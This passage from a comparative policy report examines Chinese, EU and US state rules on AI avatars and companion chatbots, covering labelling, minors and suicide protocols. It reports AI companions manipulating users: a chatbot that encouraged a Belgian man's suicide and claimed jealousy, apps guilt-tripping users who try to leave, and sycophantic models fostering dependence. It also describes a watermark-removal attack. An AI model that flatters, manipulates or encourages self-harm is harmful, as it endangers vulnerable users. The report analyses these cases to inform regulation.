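| California SB 243 | That the chatbot is artificial and not human | No continuous notice for adults | Operator | Chatbots that would not mislead a reasonable person, if the user is an adult |
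| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden data on origin; optional visible label | Meant to be hard to remove | Large AI generators; platforms from 2027 | Text; smaller generators |
| New York companion law | That the user is not communicating with a human | At the start, then periodically | Operator | None for obvious cases |
| New York advertising law | That a synthetic performer appears | Conspicuous disclosure in the advertisement | Producer or creator with actual knowledge | Sound-only advertisements; some promotion of creative works; translation |

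Differences in who must label an avatar matter most when several companies are involved. In the EU, the developer of a talking avatar can meet its duty to disclose the AI while the shop using it forgets to disclose the deepfake. New York law makes the advertisement's producer or creator responsible. The Chinese draft lets the regulator hold any of three parties responsible, which makes it harder for all of them to blame someone else, though each may assume that another has added the label.

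An unlimited duty to label also burdens harmless avatars. A cartoon presenter in a children's programme would need the same permanent notice as a photorealistic doctor selling medicine, although only the doctor is likely to deceive anyone. The EU's approach requires fewer labels on harmless figures, but a company must first decide whether its avatar is "obviously" artificial or could pass for real, and it has an interest in deciding that no label is needed.

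### How often labels are missing

In February 2026, the CAC disclosed that it had ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items for missing AI labels, its first major action under the labelling measures (Li, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, 2026). By early May, the number of removed accounts had passed 98,000, according to an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents (*China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Regulators also punished three platforms in April (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations*, 2026).

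These figures don't show how often labels are missing. That would require knowing how much AI content people posted in the same period. A rising count could mean that more people were breaking the rules or that the CAC was looking harder.

Tests outside China come closer to measuring how often platforms label AI content. In 2025, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made items to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering*. The platforms correctly labelled about 30 percent of them. Also in 2025, Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with industry-standard origin data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Both tests predate the EU's duties, and because they used Western platforms, they are poor evidence of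 compliance in China. But they show that hidden origin data helps viewers only if a platform reads it and displays the result. China's measures require platforms to do this, and California will require it in 2027.

People can also remove hidden marks deliberately. A screenshot or a new recording normally loses the metadata. Watermarks are more likely to survive, but in 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner built a tool that attacks image watermarks without access to the system that added them. In *UnMarker*, they tested it on seven schemes, and even the most resistant watermark was then detectable in only 43 percent of images. A seller who forgets a label will probably leave the hidden mark intact, but a fraudster has a motive to remove it.

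### Whether labels change what people believe

Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-made video of himself with a luxury car in August 2025. Friends congratulated him, and some rang to ask for loans. He told Xinhua (*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks*, 2026) that nobody would have believed the video a month later, when it would have needed a label.

The experiments partly support him. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed AI-made social media posts to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. They compared labels explaining how the content was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only identified the content as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it, for example by sharing it.

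In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to their opinions, their judgment of the argument's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

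The two results are compatible. Wang's video persuaded his friends because they took it as evidence that the car existed, and a label removes that evidence. A policy argument, however, can be just as good whoever wrote it. On this reasoning, a label should reduce persuasion more when an avatar poses as a satisfied customer or a doctor than when it explains why a vacuum cleaner is good value.

A deepfake can still influence people who have been told it is fake. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026). Many participants still relied on the confession when judging guilt after an explicit warning that the video was fake, including people who said they believed the warning.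 The samples were small, but the findings are a serious problem for any law that treats disclosure as a complete remedy for deepfakes.

Labels can also reduce trust in honest content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. A permanent notice on every Chinese avatar could somewhat reduce trust in honest sellers without helping buyers identify which sellers are lying.

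The commercial cost could be much higher. *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. The drop may well be smaller now that people are more used to talking to AI, but it still explains why companies might not label voluntarily. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) found in thirteen experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI also lost trust, although those exposed by someone else lost more. If labels are compulsory, honest sellers at least won't be the only ones to lose sales and trust.

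None of these experiments tested a label that stays on the screen for an hour, though permanence is the most distinctive part of Article 13. Viewers might stop noticing the label after a few minutes. For a livestream, the better argument for a permanent label is that people who join late will still see it.

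## What may an AI companion offer to a child?

A child who knows from a label that a companion is artificial can still grow attached to it. China's rules for under-18s go beyond labelling. Its interaction measures forbid companies to provide minors with an AI girlfriend, boyfriend or relative, and the virtual-human draft would apply the same ban to digital humans. The EU has no such ban. Several American states now restrict romantic chatbots for minors, and a New York law of October 2026 seems stricter than China's rules in one respect, its treatment of AI friends.

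### How many teenagers use companions

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely because surveys ask different questions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Michael Robb and Supreet Mann of Common Sense Media, an American children's media charity, reports on a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Of these, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, which ranged from practising conversation to romance.

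The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans of the same ages in September and October 2025. Its report *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* found that 64 percent used chatbots, but only 9 percent used Character.AI, probably the best-known companion app. Twelve percent said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

*Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), from the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, reports that more than 70 percent of teenagers turn to AI for advice, emotional support and companionship. That is close to Common Sense's figure for teenagers who had tried an AI companion at least once. Pew's results suggest that far fewer turn to AI for comfort.

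Romance is harder to measure. In *Hand in Hand* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology reported that 19 percent of about 1,000 American high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. The share of students with AI partners is probably much lower, because many of them could have been thinking of the same person.

### China's ban on virtual partners and relatives

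The virtual-human draft would forbid digital human services that offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other "virtual intimate relationships". According to Voice of China, it would also forbid services that get minors addicted or induce them to overspend or take up a religion. The English summary by CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, leaves out the clause on religion.

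A further ban covers content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe acts, offend against public morals, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits. The word "might" makes this very broad. A digital human that teaches skateboarding could lead a child to imitate something unsafe, and a sad story could provoke extreme emotions. Companies would have to guess how strictly the CAC would interpret the ban.

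Tong Lihua, who directs a legal aid centre for young people in Beijing, told Voice of China that rules were urgently needed. He pointed to cases abroad in which minors became absorbed in virtual partners and killed themselves. Those cases mostly involved text chatbots, which the draft would not cover.

The draft would, however, stop a performer in a motion-capture suit from playing a 15-year-old's boyfriend for money, which the interaction measures don't do because they cover only AI.

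Neither text defines "intimate". Relatives and partners are only examples, so the phrase could also cover a devoted best friend, although regulators who wanted to ban AI friends would presumably have listed them. The ban on relatives is clearer and can be harsh. For example, a company could not offer a bereaved 12-year-old a simulation of her dead mother, even if her father asked for it.

### From parental consent to a ban

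The ban in the interaction measures was added after the December 2025 draft. Article 12 of that draft let a company offer "emotional companionship" to a minor of any age if a guardian explicitly consented. The final Article 14, in City-Yuwa's translation, forbids virtual relatives, virtual partners and similar relationships for all minors, and parents cannot waive the ban.

The final measures are stricter than the December draft about certain relationships, but for other emotional AI services they require a guardian's consent only for children under 14. A 15-year-old who wants a sympathetic AI listener would have needed that consent under the draft but no longer does.

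The December draft also barred companies from simulating the relatives of elderly users, but had no such rule for minors. The final measures drop the ban for the elderly and introduce one for minors.

China's restrictions leave room for emotional AI for children. Article 6 of the final measures encourages companies to expand, in an orderly way, into uses that include care for children. The December draft had named only cultural uses and companionship for the elderly.

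Companies must instead provide a "minor mode", a restricted version of the service with time limits and periodic reminders of reality. It must let guardians:

- receive safety alerts;
- see an overview of how the child uses the service;
- block particular characters;
- limit spending.

Parents see an overview rather than the full conversations, so a teenager keeps some privacy. Under the December draft, guardians could have demanded the deletion of a minor's chat history, and a company would have needed the guardians' separate consent to pass on data collected in minor mode. The final text lets users delete their own history and requires guardians' consent to process personal information only when the child is under 14.

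Minor modes already have a mixed record in China. They began as a way to limit video gaming and now cover nearly everything minors do online. Liu Xiaochun (2025), a law professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *从限制到调控* that people still question how well they work. She attributes the problem to a lack of information, starting with the difficulty of recognising who is a child. She proposes that companies use AI to adapt the protection to each child instead of applying the same restrictions to all of them.

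Industry has started to write more detailed guidance. The Cyber Security Association of China published *向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025), a guideline on offering generative AI to minors, which took effect on 1 December 2025. Douyin, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax, which runs a companion app, helped draft it. Companies that have to follow the rules know best what is practical, but they also have a reason to keep the guidance mild.

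Dong and Wang object that the measures use too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable, and argue that the standard should also consider a user's mental state. This is a fair criticism of any age limit, since a depressed 19-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 17-year-old. But a company can check a user's age more easily than their state of mind, and it would have to examine its users' mental health to apply Dong and Wang's standard.

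### California's first law, the veto and the second law

California's SB 243 requires much less. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the companion is AI, remind the user to take breaks, and take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from producing sexually explicit images or saying that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct. Operators must also warn that companions may not suit some minors. The law still allows an operator that takes these precautions to offer a 13-year-old a romantic companion.

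In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, engaging in sexually explicit interaction, and putting a child's approval above accuracy or safety.

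In his veto message, Newsom said he supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on these products for minors. He argued that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely, and that the state couldn't prepare them for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it.

His fear was reasonable, given how the bill worked. A language model can produce a wide range of replies, and a determined teenager can often get it to produce bad ones. A company that knows this would struggle to show that harmful behaviour was not foreseeable, and its safest course would be to exclude minors. Supporters could reply that children shouldn't have access to a product that can't meet this standard. That argument is stronger for an app that sells AI girlfriends than for a general assistant that a pupil uses for homework, but AB 1064's definition of a companion was wide enough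 that it might have covered both.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced on its own initiative that it would stop open-ended chat for under-18s, and it did so by the end of November. This ban went further than the Chinese measures, which forbid certain relationships but not all conversation with a character.

Eleven months after the veto, Newsom signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. The law limits minors' time with chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents to threats of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that developers must publish a yearly assessment of risks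 to children and submit their products to independent audits.

SB 1119 addresses Newsom's objection to AB 1064 by regulating how companies manage risk. A company can complete an assessment or an audit, but it could hardly prove that its chatbot would never misbehave. The new law also moves California closer to China on the role of parents. OpenAI has offered parental controls since September 2025 and says it widened its alerts to parents in July 2026. Those controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts, so they miss many of the families where nobody is paying attention.

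### The strictest American law

Twelve US states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that most require reasonable measures to prevent certain interactions with minors, such as sexual or romantic ones, emotional manipulation and claims to be human. This duty is weaker than a flat ban, because a company can comply even if its filter sometimes fails.

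Oregon's law requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques". According to a law firm's summary quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, these include imitating a romantic partnership and asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. The second example resembles the Chinese draft's ban on inducing minors to overspend, but is more specific about the method.

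New York's law is arguably the strictest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it prohibits 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for under-18s. According to Xinhua, these include pretending to be human, building emotional dependency, encouraging self-harm and sexually explicit conversation. LaCasse reports that Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

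New York's ban seems to match China's on romantic partners and go further on friends. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) also describes pretending to be a friend as a prohibited feature. In China, a 15-year-old can apparently have an AI friend in minor mode without asking a parent.

But China forbids a kind of relationship, so a company can't make an AI girlfriend legal for a minor by having it tell the user it is software. Because New York forbids features instead, a company there might argue that a chatbot that openly calls itself an AI isn't pretending to be anyone's friend, however warmly it talks. The outcome would depend on how courts and the attorney general interpret the 12 categories.

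Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that the categories are broadly worded and partly undefined, and that it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, when a chatbot remembers a pupil's exam and asks how it went, the question could be a courtesy or a way of building dependency. The Chinese ban doesn't define "intimate" either, but a company can at least recognise that the word applies to a product it sells as a virtual boyfriend.

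An earlier New York law of 2026, A10008C, bans companions for minors on social media platforms, according to *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* by the American consumer group Public Citizen. This is closer to China's approach because it bans the product and not just some of its behaviour, but it covers only those platforms. Public Citizen also reports that both houses of New York's legislature passed a moratorium on companion chatbots in toys.

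The table shows what the laws seem to allow a company to offer a user it knows to be 16.

| Law | AI girlfriend or boyfriend | AI grandmother | AI friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction measures | No | No | Apparently yes, in minor mode |
| Virtual-human draft | No, if she or he has a human figure | No, if she has a human figure | Apparently yes |
| California SB 243 | Yes, with precautions against sexual content | Yes | Yes |
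| Oregon SB 1546 | Operator must prevent simulated romance | Yes, within limits on emotional dependence | Yes, within limits on emotional dependence |
| Washington HB 2225 | Not if it imitates a romantic partnership | Yes, without manipulative techniques | Yes, without manipulative techniques |
| New York's October 2026 law | No, on Hochul's account | Unclear | No, on Hochul's account |
| EU law | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |

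China differs most clearly from the American states in banning virtual relatives. American legislators have worried mainly about sex, romance and self-harm. The Chinese ban also protects the family from imitation, which fits the contrast that Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, draws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). The paper compares the December draft with the first New York and California laws. In her account, American law lets people choose their own artificial relationships and intervenes only at extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and judges companions by their effect on social relationships.

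Her contrast still holds fairly well for adults. The laws of 2026 have weakened it for minors, since New York, Oregon and Washington now decide which artificial relationships a teenager may have. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley and others introduced in October 2025, would go further by forbidding companies to provide AI companions to minors and requiring them to verify users' ages.

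### What the EU has instead

In the EU, a company that offers a 14-year-old an AI boyfriend has to consider three general laws, none of which mentions AI boyfriends.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company need not intend the distortion. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of an AI toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges.

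The EU rule could cover a companion that pressures a lonely child to stay online all night, but not every companion that a child loves. A regulator has to show exploitation, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm, whereas the CAC only has to show that a company provided a virtual partner to a minor. The Chinese rule is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also bans relationships that would have done no harm.

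The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines advise these platforms not to switch on AI chatbots automatically for minors. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. An app where people publish characters for others to talk to may well meet that definition, but a service that only offers private conversations with a chatbot probably doesn't, so the duty to protect minors probably wouldn't apply to it.

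Data protection law has had the most practical effect so far. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that relies on consent to process a child's data online needs a parent's consent if the child is under 16, though member states can lower that age to as young as 13. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. It later fined the company 5 million euros, as Duan and colleagues note. The authority found, among other failings, that Replika had no effective age checks, although the company said it excluded minors.

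Such cases can make a company check ages, but they don't settle what it may offer to a child whose parents have agreed. Classing companions as high-risk, as some in the European Parliament want, wouldn't settle this either. It would bring duties such as risk management and human oversight, but no ban. In November 2025, the Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a resolution proposing a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which has the power to propose laws.

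The Parliament's idea would bar 15-year-olds from all AI companions without their parents' consent, but would apparently let 16-year-olds have an AI romantic partner. China, by contrast, would let 15-year-olds talk to an AI friend but forbid AI romantic partners until 18.

### When does a company know that a user is a child?

All these limits depend on recognising children. SB 243's duties towards minors apply only if the operator "knows" that the user is one, so an operator that never asks for an age has fewer duties than one that does. The law also doesn't specify whether an operator "knows" something that is stored on its servers but that no employee has read, such as a girl's message to a chatbot saying that she is in seventh grade. A court might hold that the operator can't ignore its own records.

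MultiState finds that other states have tried different ways to avoid the problem. Some apply their restrictions if the operator knows *or should reasonably believe* that the user is a minor. The operator then can't ignore obvious signs, such as complaints about homework, but it also has a reason to search conversations for them. Other states require companies to check or estimate ages, and some apply certain restrictions to all users, so that nobody has to prove an age. Restricting all users protects privacy best and suits rules against encouraging suicide, but it would be a poor way to keep AI girlfriends from minors, because adults would lose them too.

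California's AB 1043, a separate law due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also addresses users' ages. Operating systems and app stores must ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device or account, and pass an age range to apps that request it. A developer that receives this signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. This closes much of the loophole in SB 243 without requiring identity documents, but it still relies on the age that a parent or child typed in.

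China's interaction measures require companies to ask for users' ages and to take "effective measures" to identify minors. Once a company identifies a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other measures under national rules, and it must offer a way to complain. The December draft had required the switch for *suspected* minors. The CAC dropped that word, so companies no longer seem to have a duty to act on suspicion alone, although a company that ignored strong signs could still violate the "effective measures" requirement.

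A company can check a user's age by asking for a birth date, inspecting an identity document, or estimating age from a face or behaviour. Children can easily lie about a birth date. Documents are more reliable, but many teenagers don't have one. Face estimation needs only a camera. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms for it. The best average error on a set of visa photos was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

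Age-estimation software that is off by three years can still tell a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it will mistake many 17-year-olds for adults. A company can reduce this risk by demanding more proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, but this will inconvenience many adults.

Even a fairly good age test makes many mistakes when most users are adults. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its test correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It will miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults. A third of the people it puts into minor mode will be adults, so a quick way to appeal matters.

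Opponents of age checks object that every adult has to give up some privacy so that a company can identify the children. The privacy risk is unusually high with companions, because people tell them things they wouldn't tell a friend, and an identity check can connect those confessions to a name. Identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to dispute decisions about their age.

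New York's law is meant to address this objection. According to LaCasse, companies must offer several methods, at least one of which doesn't use government identification, and must delete the age data after the check. Deletion would reduce the damage in a case like Discord's if contractors who handle appeals also obeyed the rule. A better method is to have a separate service confirm only that someone is over 18. In July 2025, the European Commission published a prototype app that lets people prove this to a website without revealing their name or birth date. The app greatly weakens the privacy objection for people who have suitable documents, but a teenager can still borrow an adult's phone.

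China has less of a choice to make between privacy and identification because its deep synthesis provisions already require companies to verify users' real identities, as Latham & Watkins point out. A phone number usually links an account to the person who opened it, but many children talk to AI on a parent's or grandparent's account.

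## What must a companion service do when a user becomes dependent or suicidal?

Adults also become attached to companions. In 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. He despaired over climate change and had offered to give his life if AI would save the planet. According to the Fudan scholar Xin Yanyan, his wife later read the conversations and found that the chatbot had encouraged him, claimed to be jealous of her and led him to believe that his children were dead.

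New York and California now require operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. China also requires operators to contact someone close to the user, and it forbids them from inducing dependence. The EU relies mainly on a general ban on harmful manipulation.

### Flattery and induced dependence

Article 8 of China's interaction measures contains two relevant bans, which apply to users of all ages. Companies may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights or interests. Duan and colleagues think the second ban covers pressure to spend money and bad investment advice.

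It is unclear how much a regulator has to prove under the first ban. City-Yuwa's Japanese translation describes a causal chain in which flattery induces dependence, which then damages relationships. Latham & Watkins's English summary only lists the three elements. If the causal reading is right, a chatbot that flatters a user with no friendships to damage might not violate the ban.

Article 10 prohibits a company from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Few companies would put such a goal in writing, but many apps have targets for how long people use them, and a regulator could treat an aggressive target as evidence of a prohibited goal.

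In *从"功能漂移"到"成本倒逼"*, Zhang Ying (张颖) (2026) asks how companies and regulators can put the bans on flattery and induced dependence into practice. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地*, by Song (宋) and Wen (温) (2026) of National Business Daily, Peking University law professor Xue Jun says that people disagree about what counts as emotional and that private one-to-one conversations are particularly hard to supervise.

Flattery can be measured, at least roughly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting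 of the model that flattered them.

These results support the reasoning behind Article 8. They also suggest that competition won't solve the problem, because users prefer the product that may be harming their relationships. But neither the results nor the measures establish how much flattery is "excessive".

Xue told Song and Wen that Doubao and other platforms withdrew their user-built agents mainly because of high compliance costs and uncertainty about the risks.

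Withdrawing a companion can hurt the people who depend on it most. In *告别"赛博恋人"？*, Cheng Liang (程靓) (2026) of the Beijing News describes a complaint from a self-described minor who had paid to unlock a companion. The user said the app kept altering the companion's personality through pop-ups, restricted romantic characters and gave no advance warning. Article 20 requires companies to announce a closure in advance if they can, but doesn't require them to help users cope with it.

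### Leaving a conversation

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by pressing the user to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. More than a third of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

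Article 19 of the interaction measures requires companies to give users an easy way to exit. If a user asks to leave by button, voice command or keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to delay them. The December 2025 draft applied this duty only to "emotional companionship" services, but the final text applies it to every service the measures cover.

The rule still leaves companies some room to interpret what counts as a command to quit. Someone who types "I should really go to bed" is saying goodbye but may not be giving such a command, so a chatbot that recognises only fixed keywords could respond by pleading with the user to stay. The New York and California companion laws have no equivalent rule for users of any age.

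### Timed reminders

In China, a company that notices signs of excessive dependence or addiction must remind the user prominently, for example in a pop-up, that AI generated the content. It must also remind users every two hours of continuous use to watch their time. Latham & Watkins's summary limits the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation of Article 18 it applies to all users.

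The final version is milder than the December draft, which would have required services to tell users to pause after two hours and to show a pop-up about AI at first use and at each new login. Companies must still make clear that users are dealing with AI, but they can choose how unless a user shows signs of dependence.

In New York, after the opening notice, operators must remind users at least every three hours of a continuing interaction that they are not communicating with a human. California requires three-hourly reminders only for users the operator knows are minors, and these must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot is artificial. Singer and Sheehan compare California's three hours with China's two without mentioning that adults in California get no timed reminder. From January 2027, Washington's law will require a reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for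 minors. The EU's AI Act sets no interval.

All these intervals miss heavy use that is spread over many short sessions, which is a common pattern. A person who opens a companion app ten times a day for 20 minutes each time spends more than three hours on it but never reaches two hours of continuous use. China's separate duty to respond to signs of dependence could cover this person if the company looks at total use.

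### When a user mentions suicide

New York requires every AI companion to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. California requires a similar referral, and its protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm.

California also requires operators to publish details of their protocol on their websites. From 1 July 2027, they must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use, without identifying users. The office will publish data from the reports. The referral counts will be hard to interpret, because a careless company that detects no users in crisis will report zero referrals.

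Some chatbot apps failed even to refer suicidal users to help properly in 2025. For *Performance of Mental Health Chatbot Agents in Detecting and Managing Suicidal Ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbot apps increasingly suicidal messages. None met the study's standard for an adequate response, and about half were inadequate even by a looser standard. Newer models may well do better, but the results show why a law might require the whole protocol to work, rather than just a hotline number somewhere in the app.

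China's Article 13 requires companies to produce calming content and encourage users to seek help if they show extreme emotions. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide, self-harm or another extreme danger to life or health, the company must intervene, for example by providing assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies if the user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. Duan and colleagues write that companies must contact the guardian or emergency contact "when necessary", but City-Yuwa's translation does not include that qualification.

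In the Belgian case, an American company would have had to give the man a crisis number, while a Chinese company would have had to get in touch with his emergency contact, quite possibly his wife.

The December draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan called this logistically complicated and cited the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse. The final text dropped the takeover but requires companies to ask all users for a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had required only minors and elderly people to provide emergency contacts at registration.

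An article in the People's Daily's overseas edition, *给"AI陪伴"划定安全边界* (2026), reports that the apps EVE and MoMood already require adults to enter their name, their identity number and an emergency contact's phone number.

Unlike a hotline, a relative can go to the person's home and stay there. But some people confide in a chatbot because they don't want their family to know, and some are in distress because of their family. These users may enter a false contact number or stop mentioning suicide. Article 13 requires companies to protect privacy while they identify risks, but gives adults no right to refuse the call to a relative.

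False alarms make this choice harder. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the same rate, a companion service with a million weekly users would have 1,500 such users. If its software detected 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, it would raise 1,350 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. Sending an unnecessary hotline message does little harm, but nearly 10,000 unnecessary calls to relatives would do a lot. A Chinese company therefore has good reason to have trained staff check an alarm before calling anyone, even though the final text no longer requires a person to take over the chat.

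### What the virtual-human draft asks for

China's other text, the virtual-human draft, seems much weaker on suicide. Reuters' *Govt regulates digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) reports that providers are "encouraged" to intervene and offer professional assistance when users show suicidal or self-harming tendencies, but CGTN (2026) says they "must actively intervene".

Reuters is probably right. Huang and CTILS both describe the draft's compulsory safety systems, and neither lists suicide intervention among them. CGTN may have confused the draft with the interaction measures, which do make intervention compulsory. The five agencies issued those measures on 10 April, the same day CGTN published its account.

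According to Huang, Article 15 of the draft would require providers and businesses that use digital humans to have systems for monitoring risks, responding to emergencies and warning against addiction. He also advises retailers not to use excessive emotional design to keep customers engaged, and not to obstruct them when they leave. But a retailer using a sales avatar would apparently have no duty to call a customer's family. If the avatar is also an AI companion, the interaction measures impose the stricter duty.

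### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four further conditions hold:

- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect;
- it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
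- it causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices apply this ban to companion apps. They describe an app that imitates human speech and emotion, uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages behaviour resembling addiction and may cause serious harm such as suicide. The ban can therefore apply to a companion app even without a law specifically about companions.

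The EU's ban on manipulative AI does not cover every companion that people become dependent on. Dependence usually develops over hundreds of small choices to keep talking, so a regulator may struggle to identify a decision that manipulation caused. The harm must also be significant. A man who gives up his weekly card game to talk to an AI has arguably suffered the damage to relationships that China's Article 8 describes, but that harm would probably not meet the EU's threshold.

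The guidelines also give an example of a permitted system, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It may cause them discomfort, but the Commission doesn't consider significant harm likely. This confirms that manipulation isn't banned unless significant harm is at least likely.

| Duty | China's interaction measures | New York companion law | California SB 243 | EU AI Act |
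|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to induce dependence in adults | Yes | No specific duty | No specific duty | Only in cases of significant harm |
| Reminder during long use | Every two hours, to watch the time | Every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human | Every three hours, for known minors only | None |
| Suicidal user | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | No specific duty |
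| Let users leave without pressure | Yes | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Reporting on crisis response | In safety assessments sent to the regulator | None | Protocol online; yearly report from July 2027 | No specific duty |

### Do companions make people lonelier?

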